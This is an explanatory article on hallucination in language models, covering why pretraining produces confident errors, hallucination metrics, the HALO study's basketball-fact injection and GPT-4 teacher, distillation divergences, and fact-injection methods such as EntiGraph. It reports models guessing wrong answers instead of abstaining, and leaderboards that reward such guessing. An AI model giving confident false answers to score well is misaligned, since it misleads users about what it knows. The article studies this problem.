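# Knowledge injection and teacher-student training as ways to reduce hallucinations in language models

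## Hallucinations, stored facts and learning from a teacher

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Researchers use the term hallucination for output that reads fluently but is false or has no basis in the document the user supplied. One family of remedies, knowledge injection, trains missing facts into the model. Another trains or prompts the model with the outputs of a teacher, which may be a larger model or a copy of the same model with a document in its prompt.

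### Why a model answers without having the fact

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes each token's probability of coming next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, each adjustment raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

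*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. It can still reproduce many facts because training adjusted its weights to make them likely outputs. The facts a model can produce without a document in the prompt are its parametric knowledge. Researchers measure this knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model answers without access to any document.

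Suppose a prompt asks for someone's birthday. If the weights hold the date, the right tokens get most of the probability. Otherwise, the probability spreads over many dates, but it still adds up to one and the software still picks something. "I don't know" is another possible continuation, but the software picks it only if training has made it likely at that point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

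Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, also proved that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The share of errors in the model's own writing then obeys

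error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. What remains is the sorting error, and it must be large for birthdays missing from the training text, because no pattern links a person to a date. A companion theorem gives a figure: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the share not yet seen at all.

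This theorem is about rare, arbitrary facts, and it leaves some hallucinations unexplained. For example, models have often invented references, even though titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neural networks may simply be worse than databases at storing titles. The theorem also doesn't constrain a model after further training. A system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

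### Errors about the world and errors about a text

A factuality error is a statement that contradicts facts about the world. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error is a statement that the text given to the model does not support. Their example is a model that is given a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and, when asked what harm the passage describes, answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities.

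A summary can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, as when a model accurately summarises a mistaken document. It can also be correct but unfaithful if the model adds a true detail that the document never mentions. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since a model that misreads the document it is given does not obviously need more facts in its weights. Definitions also vary in breadth. Alansari and Luqman count ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic as faithfulness errors, which many tests of factual recall don't measure.

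### Correct, wrong and abstained

A model's response to a factual question can be correct, wrong or an abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and abstain on 40. If further training changes this to 50 correct and 50 wrong, its accuracy rises by ten points, but it also hallucinates two and a half times as often.

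Real models differ by as much on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI built around these three outcomes. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
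|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gives almost three times as many false answers. The number of false answers can also change while a model's weights stay fixed. In their own run of SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. When they added a line to each question stating that only correct answers would earn credit, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Most leaderboards score models by this rule, usually without stating it. According to the 2026 article, guessing persists because developers select the models that score best on these leaderboards, and guessing scores better than abstaining.

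The term "hallucination rate" also needs care because sources use different denominators. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 hard questions from fields such as law and medicine, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide them by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, counting partly correct answers as failures. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 39% accuracy on this test, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, or roughly 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions asked.

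They also report a net score, which is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. A model that abstained every time would have scored zero and come fourth of the 36 models they tested. Models have improved a great deal since. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in 100. Its hallucination rate by this definition is still around 57%, because about 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but neither rate means much without the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

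### Giving the same answer twice

The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 were inconsistent as well as wrong. Some researchers call this confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answering without sufficient knowledge, so that repeated answers are arbitrary or conflict. An easy check is to ask the question twice and distrust answers that differ, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A model whose training text repeated a mistake may give that mistake every time.

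Kalai and colleagues ran such a check on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The counts per 100 questions below are calculated from the article's scores and may be off by one because of rounding.

| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained, no check | Correct / wrong / abstained, with check |
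|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones from every model. When a wrong answer remained, the model had either made compatible mistakes twice or misjudged its own answers as agreeing. More than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave were wrong. Training a model to be more consistent therefore does not by itself make it more truthful, and a study that measures only agreement between answers cannot distinguish consistency from truthfulness.

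### Putting facts into the weights

Knowledge injection means further training that aims to put chosen facts into a model's weights. Authors do not use the term uniformly. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, also apply it to finding relevant documents and placing them in the prompt, which they call dynamic knowledge injection. In their notation a model M with weights θ then answers a question x as

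y = M(x, R(x, K); θ)

where R fetches material from a knowledge base K and θ stays as it was. Here that technique goes by its more common name, retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. What they call static knowledge embedding changes θ itself, so that the model later answers from x alone. Only this kind of method, including variants that store the facts in small added sets of weights, counts as knowledge injection here.

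A common way to inject knowledge into a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a pretrained model on example prompts and target answers. Unlike retrieval, this approach requires retraining whenever the facts change, and each round risks forgetting, the loss of facts or skills that the model had before.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model, which is often larger. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student, either frozen at an earlier point in training or given extra information such as a document or a worked solution.

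If the teacher only provides a written answer, the student gets a hard label at each position, which is a single token to treat as correct. If the student's developers can read the teacher's probabilities, they can use soft labels, which give the whole distribution over next tokens. When the software always picks the most likely token, a teacher that gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4 writes the same word as one that gives "Paris" 0.99, so the hard label doesn't show the difference in their probabilities.

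To train on either kind of label, one needs a measure of how far the student is off. Write T(a) for the teacher's probability of token a at some position and S(a) for the student's. The usual measure is cross-entropy, summed over the vocabulary:

CE(T, S) = −Σ T(a) log S(a)

With a hard label, T puts all its probability on one token, and the sum shrinks to −log S of that token. This is the loss in pretraining and SFT. With soft labels, as Song and Zheng (2026) set out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cross-entropy splits into the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely its probability is spread, and a remainder called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training the student cannot change a fixed teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy amounts to lowering the forward KL. Swapping the roles of the two models gives the reverse KL:

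Forward KL = Σ T(a) log(T(a) / S(a))

Reverse KL = Σ S(a) log(S(a) / T(a))

Both are zero when the distributions match. They differ in whose probabilities weight the sum, and for a missing fact this makes a large difference. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, the right answer and a wrong one. The teacher gives the right answer 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. With natural logarithms, which yield units called nats:

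Forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 6.12 − 0.23 = 5.89

Reverse KL = 0.001 ln(0.001 / 0.9) + 0.999 ln(0.999 / 0.1) ≈ −0.01 + 2.30 = 2.29

Nearly all of the forward KL comes from the right answer, which has a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student, while nearly all of the reverse KL comes from the wrong answer, where the opposite holds. If the student's probability for the right answer fell to one in a million, the forward KL would rise to about 12.1, while the reverse KL would stay at about 2.3, its upper limit in this example. The two differ even more in how strongly they push the student toward the right answer. At the student's original probability, the gradient with respect to its raw score for the right answer, before conversion to a probability, has a size of about 0.9 for the forward KL and 0.009 for the reverse.

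By this calculation, the forward KL is much better for teaching the student a fact it lacks. However, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes how a student too small to match the teacher everywhere may spread its probability too thinly under the forward KL. With the reverse KL, the student can instead settle on one option to which the teacher assigns high probability and ignore the others.

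Developers must also choose which text to compare the two models on. Off-policy training uses text from another source, such as a reference answer or the teacher's output, while on-policy training uses text the student writes, with the teacher supplying its probabilities at each step. If a student begins a biography with the wrong birthplace, a correct biography from the teacher doesn't show it how to continue, but on-policy training provides the teacher's probabilities for the sentence the student wrote. Song and Zheng caution that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a faulty beginning.

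The choice of text and the choice of divergence are independent, although people often pair on-policy training with the reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied them separately. On both kinds of text, the forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it. The choice of text had an effect two to three times smaller than the choice of divergence.

A low divergence shows only that student and teacher agree. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports an extreme case from on-policy training with Llama-3.1-8B teachers on science and medical questions. Early in training, the forward KL became small while the teacher's entropy approached 12 nats, roughly the entropy of a uniform choice among 163,000 tokens. Teacher and student matched because both were close to guessing at random on the student's own text. Divergence can be equally low when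 the teacher is confidently wrong and the student has learned to repeat the error.

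## The HALO study of 2023: injected basketball facts and a GPT-4 teacher

In *HALO*, published in August 2023, Elaraby, Lu and colleagues at TikTok tried both knowledge injection and teacher-student training on the same small model and compared the results using HaloCheck, a score they developed. The student was BLOOM 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4. BLOOM 7B was weak even then, and stronger open models such as Llama 2 came out during the study.

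Later writers pair the two methods largely because of *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, January 2024). It sorts more than thirty-two techniques into a taxonomy, with HALO as the only study under the heading "Knowledge Injection and Teacher-Student Approaches". That heading falls under supervised fine-tuning, which fits HALO's knowledge injection but not its use of a teacher, because GPT-4's answers went into BLOOM's prompt and did not change its weights. The survey lists Mind's Mirror, which does train small models to do what a larger one can, under prompting techniques. It also omits HALO's results, which are more modest than the study's separate category might suggest.

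### Scoring the agreement between five answers

HaloCheck needs no answer key. The software asks the student the same question five times, a number that Elaraby and colleagues call arbitrary, and compares all ten pairs of answers. It makes the comparisons with an entailment model, a smaller neural network that estimates how likely one sentence is to imply another, contradict it, or do neither.

Answers may run to several sentences, so the ten comparisons use a procedure that Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) developed in *SummaC* to check summaries against their source documents. They had noticed that entailment models do badly on whole texts. In one of their examples, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document implied a summary, although the document did not support the summary's last sentence. SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences, tests each summary sentence against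 every document sentence, and keeps its highest score. The three summary sentences in the example then score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the summary's score is their mean, 0.67.

HaloCheck puts two of the student's answers in the places of document and summary. Each pair gets a score from −1 for total contradiction to 1 for full agreement, and HaloCheck is the mean of the ten. (Probabilities of entailment can't go below zero, so contradiction must count against a pair in some way, but the paper gives no formula for this.)

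Suppose that each answer is a single sentence naming a year, and that an ideal entailment model gives 1 to a pair with the same year and −1 to a pair with different years. If three answers name 1987 and two name 1921, there are three agreeing pairs among the first group and one in the second. The other six pairs conflict, so

HaloCheck = (4 × 1 + 6 × (−1)) / 10 = −0.2

The same arithmetic gives the scores for other splits:

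| How the five answers split | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.2 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 3 | 7 | −0.4 |
| All different | 0 | 10 | −1 |

When asked when LNB Pro A, the top French basketball league, was founded, BLOOM gave five different years between 1979 and 1998, and the HaloCheck score was −0.91. When asked which teams played in the 1972 NBA Finals, it named the Lakers and the Knicks all five times, but the score was only 0.11 because the answers disagreed about the number of games and other details that the question hadn't asked for. A model that gives longer answers can therefore score worse than one that gives shorter answers but is no more reliable on the question itself.

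Elaraby and colleagues also make a small mathematical error. They assume that the order of two answers doesn't affect the score, but SummaC averages only over the sentences of the second text. For example, if the first answer is "The Lakers won. They beat the Knicks." and the second is "The Lakers won," the first fully supports the second and the ideal score is 1. In the opposite order, "They beat the Knicks" has no support, and the score drops to about 0.5.

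### What the human ratings covered

To validate the HaloCheck score, two annotators rated 500 sets of five answers, 100 from each of five versions of the system. They rated consistency from 1 to 5 by how many of the five answers agreed. They rated factuality by checking each answer against Wikipedia, giving it 1, 2 or 3 points, and averaging over the set. HaloCheck had a correlation of 0.82 with consistency and 0.67 with factuality. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also compares repeated answers, had correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 and took two and a half times as long to compute.

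A correlation of 0.67 means that the score accounts for about 45% of the variation in the factuality ratings (0.67 squared). Even that may overstate how well the score works, because the annotators' sets came from versions with and without GPT-4's help. If the help made answers both truer and more alike, pooling the versions would raise the correlation. It could be lower within a single version, where one would want to tell good answers from bad.

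The more serious gap is that the paper doesn't use its factuality ratings to show whether either method made the answers truer. The team had ratings for BLOOM before injection, after injection, and with the teacher, but the paper uses them only to validate HaloCheck and gives no average for any version. Its main results all measure agreement.

### Injecting the basketball facts

The facts concerned 1,121 entities linked to the National Basketball Association (NBA), including players, teams and awards. For each entity, Elaraby and colleagues took summaries from Wikipedia and triples from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in the form subject, relation, object. They trained the model on the triples as written, for example "Nikola Jokic drafted by Denver Nuggets". Together the summaries and triples made about 54,000 training samples. Each sample began with the marker TRUE_FACT where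 an ordinary fine-tuning example has an instruction, and training ran for 100 passes over the data.

They tried two schedules for training BLOOM. Intermediate tuning used the facts alone and then a general set of instructions and answers, while combined tuning used both at once. They compared the two to check for forgetting, since the second stage of intermediate tuning might have erased the facts learned in the first.

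GPT-4 wrote about 250 questions from the summaries and triples of 100 randomly chosen entities, and the team kept 151. Before injection, BLOOM's mean HaloCheck score on these questions was −0.38. Summaries alone raised it to −0.22 with intermediate tuning and −0.18 with combined tuning. Summaries and triples together raised it to −0.11 and −0.12 respectively, so the general fine-tuning doesn't seem to have undone the injection. No run used triples alone, so it is unclear whether their format helped or only the additional facts. GPT-4 scored 0.72 on the same questions without injection.

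In terms of the idealised table above, injection moved BLOOM from roughly a 3–1–1 split to slightly better than 3–2. The improvement was statistically significant, but on average the model still contradicted itself about facts from its own training samples.

Individual answers suggest that some of the gain was in accuracy as well as agreement. Before injection, BLOOM named the Knicks three times and the Celtics twice as winners of the 1952 Finals. After combined tuning, it gave the correct answer, the Minneapolis Lakers, all five times. A second example shows how poorly HaloCheck tracks this kind of progress. Asked for the home arena of the Golden State Warriors, BLOOM gave the Oracle Arena, the team's former home, in all five answers before injection and the correct Chase Center in all five afterward. Agreement among the answers was near perfect both times.

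The HALO study has no count of correct, wrong and declined answers for its 151 questions. GPT-4 supplied an answer with each question, but the team didn't use these answers for evaluation because they weren't always factual. Because the questions came from the injected entities, they are a fair test of whether training stored those facts, but they can't show how 100 passes over basketball text affected BLOOM's answers on other subjects.

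The team also did not compare injection with putting the summary behind each question in BLOOM's prompt, although they already had those summaries. They accept that retrieval is a valid alternative but say they preferred a teacher because it can tailor its answers and converse over several rounds, although they tested only one round. Later studies of injection, covered in the next section, have better controls.

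### Putting GPT-4's answer in the prompt

The teacher half of the study involves no training. The software tells GPT-4 that it is an NBA expert, asks it to answer accurately and step by step, and places its answer before the question in BLOOM's prompt. Elaraby and colleagues also tried GPT-4 without the request for steps. The mean HaloCheck scores, when BLOOM received help on every question, were:

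| Student | No teacher | Teacher, step by step | Teacher, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B, no injection | −0.38 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Intermediate injection | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Combined injection | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The teacher raised the score far more than injection did, and when GPT-4's answer was always in the prompt, injection made almost no difference. This is unsurprising, since a model that can copy an answer depends little on injected facts. More surprisingly, BLOOM scored well below GPT-4's own 0.72 even with that answer in the prompt. The system could simply show the user GPT-4's answer and skip BLOOM, but the study doesn't cover this option.

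The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. Without the request for steps, GPT-4 wrote that LNB Pro A was founded in 1987, and BLOOM answered 1987, which Elaraby and colleagues mark as wrong. With steps, GPT-4 wrote that the league began in 1921 as the French championship and took the name Ligue Nationale de Basket in 1987. BLOOM then answered 1921, which they mark as right. The founding date is debatable, but their second example is clearer. Without steps, GPT-4 named the Celtics as winners of the 1958 Finals, and BLOOM repeated it. With steps, GPT-4 correctly named the St. Louis Hawks, and so did BLOOM.

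In the 1958 case, BLOOM's sampled answers all agreed, both when GPT-4 was right and when it was wrong, so HaloCheck could not have flagged the error. Over the whole test, the teacher without steps scored better on HaloCheck, with 0.53 compared with 0.41 for plain BLOOM. Elaraby and colleagues still recommend asking for steps because they expect this to make answers more factual, though somewhat less consistent. They may well be right, but their evidence is two chosen examples, and the recommendation conflicts with their own metric.

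Steps can also introduce errors, since a longer answer contains more claims that may be false. GPT-4's account of the 1958 Finals dates the series from 5 to 13 April. Elsewhere in the paper, a set of BLOOM's answers gets a HaloCheck score of 0.73. Most of those answers give 1 to 13 April, and the authors present the set as a case where the score matches the answers' correctness. At least one of the two start dates must be wrong.

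### Asking only when the answers disagree

Calling GPT-4 for every question is expensive, so the team also used HaloCheck to decide when to call it. BLOOM answers each question five times, and the software calls GPT-4 only if the answers' HaloCheck score falls below a threshold. The team tried thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Calling GPT-4 selectively gave higher final scores than calling it every time, but raising the threshold above 0.2 added little. Knowledge injection did help here, raising the final scores and reducing the number of calls, though about 65% of questions still triggered a call at a threshold of 0.

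The choice of metric largely explains why calling the teacher less often gives a better result. In a hypothetical pair of questions, BLOOM might score 0.9 alone on the first and 0.4 with the teacher, whose long answer leads it to vary its wording and details. On the second, it might score −0.7 alone and 0.4 with the teacher. Calling the teacher for both questions gives a mean of 0.4, while calling it only when BLOOM scores below 0 gives 0.65. Because the same score is used to choose which answers to keep and then to grade them, the system gets credit for every answer on which BLOOM was already consistent. If the first question were the one about the Warriors' arena, the system would keep an outdated answer without giving the teacher a chance to correct it.

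Later work suggests that such cases are common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made these errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The paper also tested semantic entropy, a widely used score that, like HaloCheck, uses disagreement between samples as a warning sign. It rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 82 to 92% of the time when errors varied, but only 36 to 54% of the time when they were repeated. Guessing would give 50%.

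Fine-tuning for conversation may make this worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers that models of 7 to 14 billion weights had assigned very high probability. The fine-tuned models repeated 68.4% of these errors identically in ten more samples. Semantic entropy, measured as Tan and colleagues did, fell from 0.78 in models with pretraining only to 0.51 after fine-tuning. Agreement can still be useful, since the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on much larger models removed many wrong answers. But HaloCheck's correlations with human ratings all come from versions of BLOOM 7B, so they are a poor guide to how it would perform on another model.

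A second model can catch some errors that a consistency check misses. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. HALO cannot catch errors this way because it never consults the teacher about an answer that the student gives consistently. The study also did not test having BLOOM decline to answer when the score was low. At threshold 0, BLOOM would have abstained on about 65% of the questions, but this test would have avoided paying for GPT-4 and shown how much the teacher adds beyond the warning from a low score.

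### Selective calls since HALO

A cascade is a system that tries a cheap model first and a stronger one when necessary. Two months after HALO, *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) used nearly the same trigger on reasoning problems, sending a question to the stronger model when the weaker one's sampled answers disagreed. In an ordinary cascade, the stronger model answers the question itself, which avoids the loss HALO incurred by routing GPT-4's answer through BLOOM.

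Disagreement between models has turned out to be a weaker signal for factual recall than for other tasks. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, compared answers from three small models and called Llama-3.1-70B when they differed. With 40% of the large model's computation, the cascade matched it on French-to-English translation and slightly beat it on questions about a supplied passage, 84.3% to 82.7%. On TriviaQA, a closed-book test, the cascade scored 75.0% against the large model's 80.7%. A trigger based on one small model's token probabilities did better, at 77.6%. The researchers attribute this to small models often disagreeing on short factual answers whether or not one of them is right. These percentages are accuracies, and abstentions were not counted separately.

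A larger model isn't always the better teacher either. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model built for one narrow task scored 92.7% alone, while the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 87.5%. Handing the small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma gave 93.4%, which the paper does not claim as an improvement. Handing over half of its answers gave 87.7%, because Gemma was worse at the task.

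The closest successor to HALO's teacher is the system in *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which stores the teacher's answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a reusable strategy along with each answer it gave. When a similar question arrived, the software added the two closest entries to the prompt of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a set of school mathematics problems with many near-duplicates, this cut calls to Gemini from 59% of questions to 31% and raised the system's accuracy from 66.0% to 70.4%. On multiple-choice questions about NASA's history, calls fell only from 26.7% to 22.5%, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%. Stored answers tend to be less useful for factual questions like these, because the date of one space mission is little help with another, while a worked mathematics problem can show how to solve the next one. The system answered every NASA question, so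 about 27% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 21% for Gemini on its own.

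## Training facts into the weights

HALO's student contradicted itself about basketball facts even after 100 passes over them. Other experiments show that a model can learn to reproduce a sentence perfectly and still fail a question about it, which is why repetition helps so little. The injection methods that work best change the training text more than the training procedure.

### Documents, question-answer pairs and triples

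The simplest method is continued pretraining, which runs the pretraining procedure again on new documents. For a document made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

document loss = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Every token counts, whether or not it carries a fact. To test recall, researchers ask closed-book questions about the documents.

Developers usually want to add facts to a model that already follows instructions, but Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) explain in *DKL* that training on raw documents erodes that ability. Their method instead trains the base model, the version from before instruction training, and adds the resulting change in weights, scaled by a factor α of at most 1, to the instruction-following model. In a test on questions about an IBM storage manual, accuracy rose from 54% to 79% where a search system had failed to find the right passage.

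A second method is SFT on question-answer pairs, which another language model usually writes from the documents. The loss covers only the answer:

answer loss = −Σ log P(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Training on question-answer pairs teaches the model to produce a fact in response to a question, which is how users will ask for it. But the model learns only the facts that the pairs cover, and Bhushan and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that the pairs cover a whole collection of documents. A fair test needs questions that did not appear in training, since otherwise the model could pass by repeating memorised answers.

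Knowledge-graph triples are more compact. The developer writes each one out as text, as in HALO, and can train on it with the document loss. The usual test is to give the model the subject and relation and ask for the object. Much of the work on triples is called knowledge editing, which *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from learning a body of documents. Some editing methods restrict how far fine-tuning can change the model, while others try to locate the weights that store a fact and change only those. Deductive closure training derives what follows from the new fact and trains the model on those consequences too.

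The fourth kind of training data is many synthetic rewordings of one source. Training again uses the document loss and testing again uses closed-book questions, so any improvement over raw documents must come from the change in text.

### Why one wording is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies, so the models could learn facts about these people only from that text. Templates turned each person's six attributes into six sentences. One person, Anya Briar Forger, works at Meta Platforms. The table shows that fact at each stage, from the record to the test.

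| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Record | Anya Briar Forger, employer, Meta Platforms |
| Source sentence, fifth of six | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. |
| Reworded | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| Reworded, with the name repeated | Anya Briar Forger developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| Test question | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? |

After pretraining on the biographies, the models were fine-tuned on questions and answers about half the people, then tested on the same kinds of questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes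 over the data solved the problem.

Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Five wordings with a fixed sentence order gave only 41%, while five orderings of the same six sentences gave 70%. These scores count exact matches and do not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

The document loss explains the result. At the word "Meta", it measures the probability of that word given everything earlier in the biography, including Anya's birth date, birthplace, university and subject. The model can reduce the loss by tying "Meta" to that combination of details rather than to her name alone, but the test question supplies only the name. If the sentence order keeps changing, her name is the only detail that always comes before the employer.

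Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the model's internal activations. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier reading the activations just after the name predicted the employer barely better than always guessing the most common one. A classifier reading the activations just before the employer appeared was right almost every time. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right just after the name.

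Recall also improved without rewriting every biography. When pretraining included questions and answers about half the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Rewriting some people's biographies also improved recall for people whose biographies were unchanged.

However, rewording does not help with questions that reverse the order of a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. When a description came before the name in training, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in training, the model could never name the person from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The loss is the reason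 here too, because a sentence that starts with a name trains the probability of the description given the name, and the loss does not include the probability of the name given the description.

More data of the usual kind may not fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that it persists after trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. They found that also training on reversed text, with names left intact, greatly improves performance on reversed questions. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%.

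### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues applied the idea of varied text to real documents. They used 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a text. Then, given the text and two or three of those entities, it writes a passage about how they are related. For Anya's biography, one passage might connect her with Meta Platforms and another might connect Meta Platforms with her university, so that each fact would appear alongside different information.

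The resulting text had 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the source. Continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B used two passes over this text, with some ordinary pretraining data mixed in to limit forgetting. The test had 4,609 four-option questions, each reworded to name the article and its author.

Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts alone left accuracy below 39.5%, and simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. Accuracy grew log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on these questions without the texts, so the student can't simply have absorbed what GPT-4 already knew.

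A quarter of blind guesses on a four-option test are correct, which makes the scores look better than the recall behind them. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this rough calculation, k rose from 19% to 42%. The model could not abstain, and after training it still answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly.

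It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of learning in which training stores only relations that the text states outright. If a source links A to B and B to C, the student learns those two links but not the one from A to C. EntiGraph writes that link down. In their formula, a missing relation that each new passage has probability a of supplying is still missing after t passages with probability

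(1 − a)ᵗ

If a, the chance that a single passage supplies a given relation, is 1%, the chance that the relation is still missing after 500 passages is below 1%. If a is 0.1%, that chance is 61%. Easy relations therefore appear early and difficult ones more slowly. Accuracy eventually levels off because rewriting cannot supply a fact that does not follow from the source.

The study also counted false statements, which few injection studies do. After further instruction training, the models summarized the articles from the title and author alone, and GPT-4 checked each claim against the article. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts made more false claims and added few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more true claims with only a small increase in false ones, similar to the levels of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These results are better evidence of reduced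 hallucination than the multiple-choice scores, though they depend on GPT-4's judgement.

### Active Reading

EntiGraph always asks for the same kind of text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model instead proposes ways of studying each document and applies them one at a time. It might put events on a timeline, write quiz questions or connect the document with related facts. In a second version of the method, the prompt describes the upcoming test, such as a trivia competition. The model first writes likely questions and then devises a study strategy for each.

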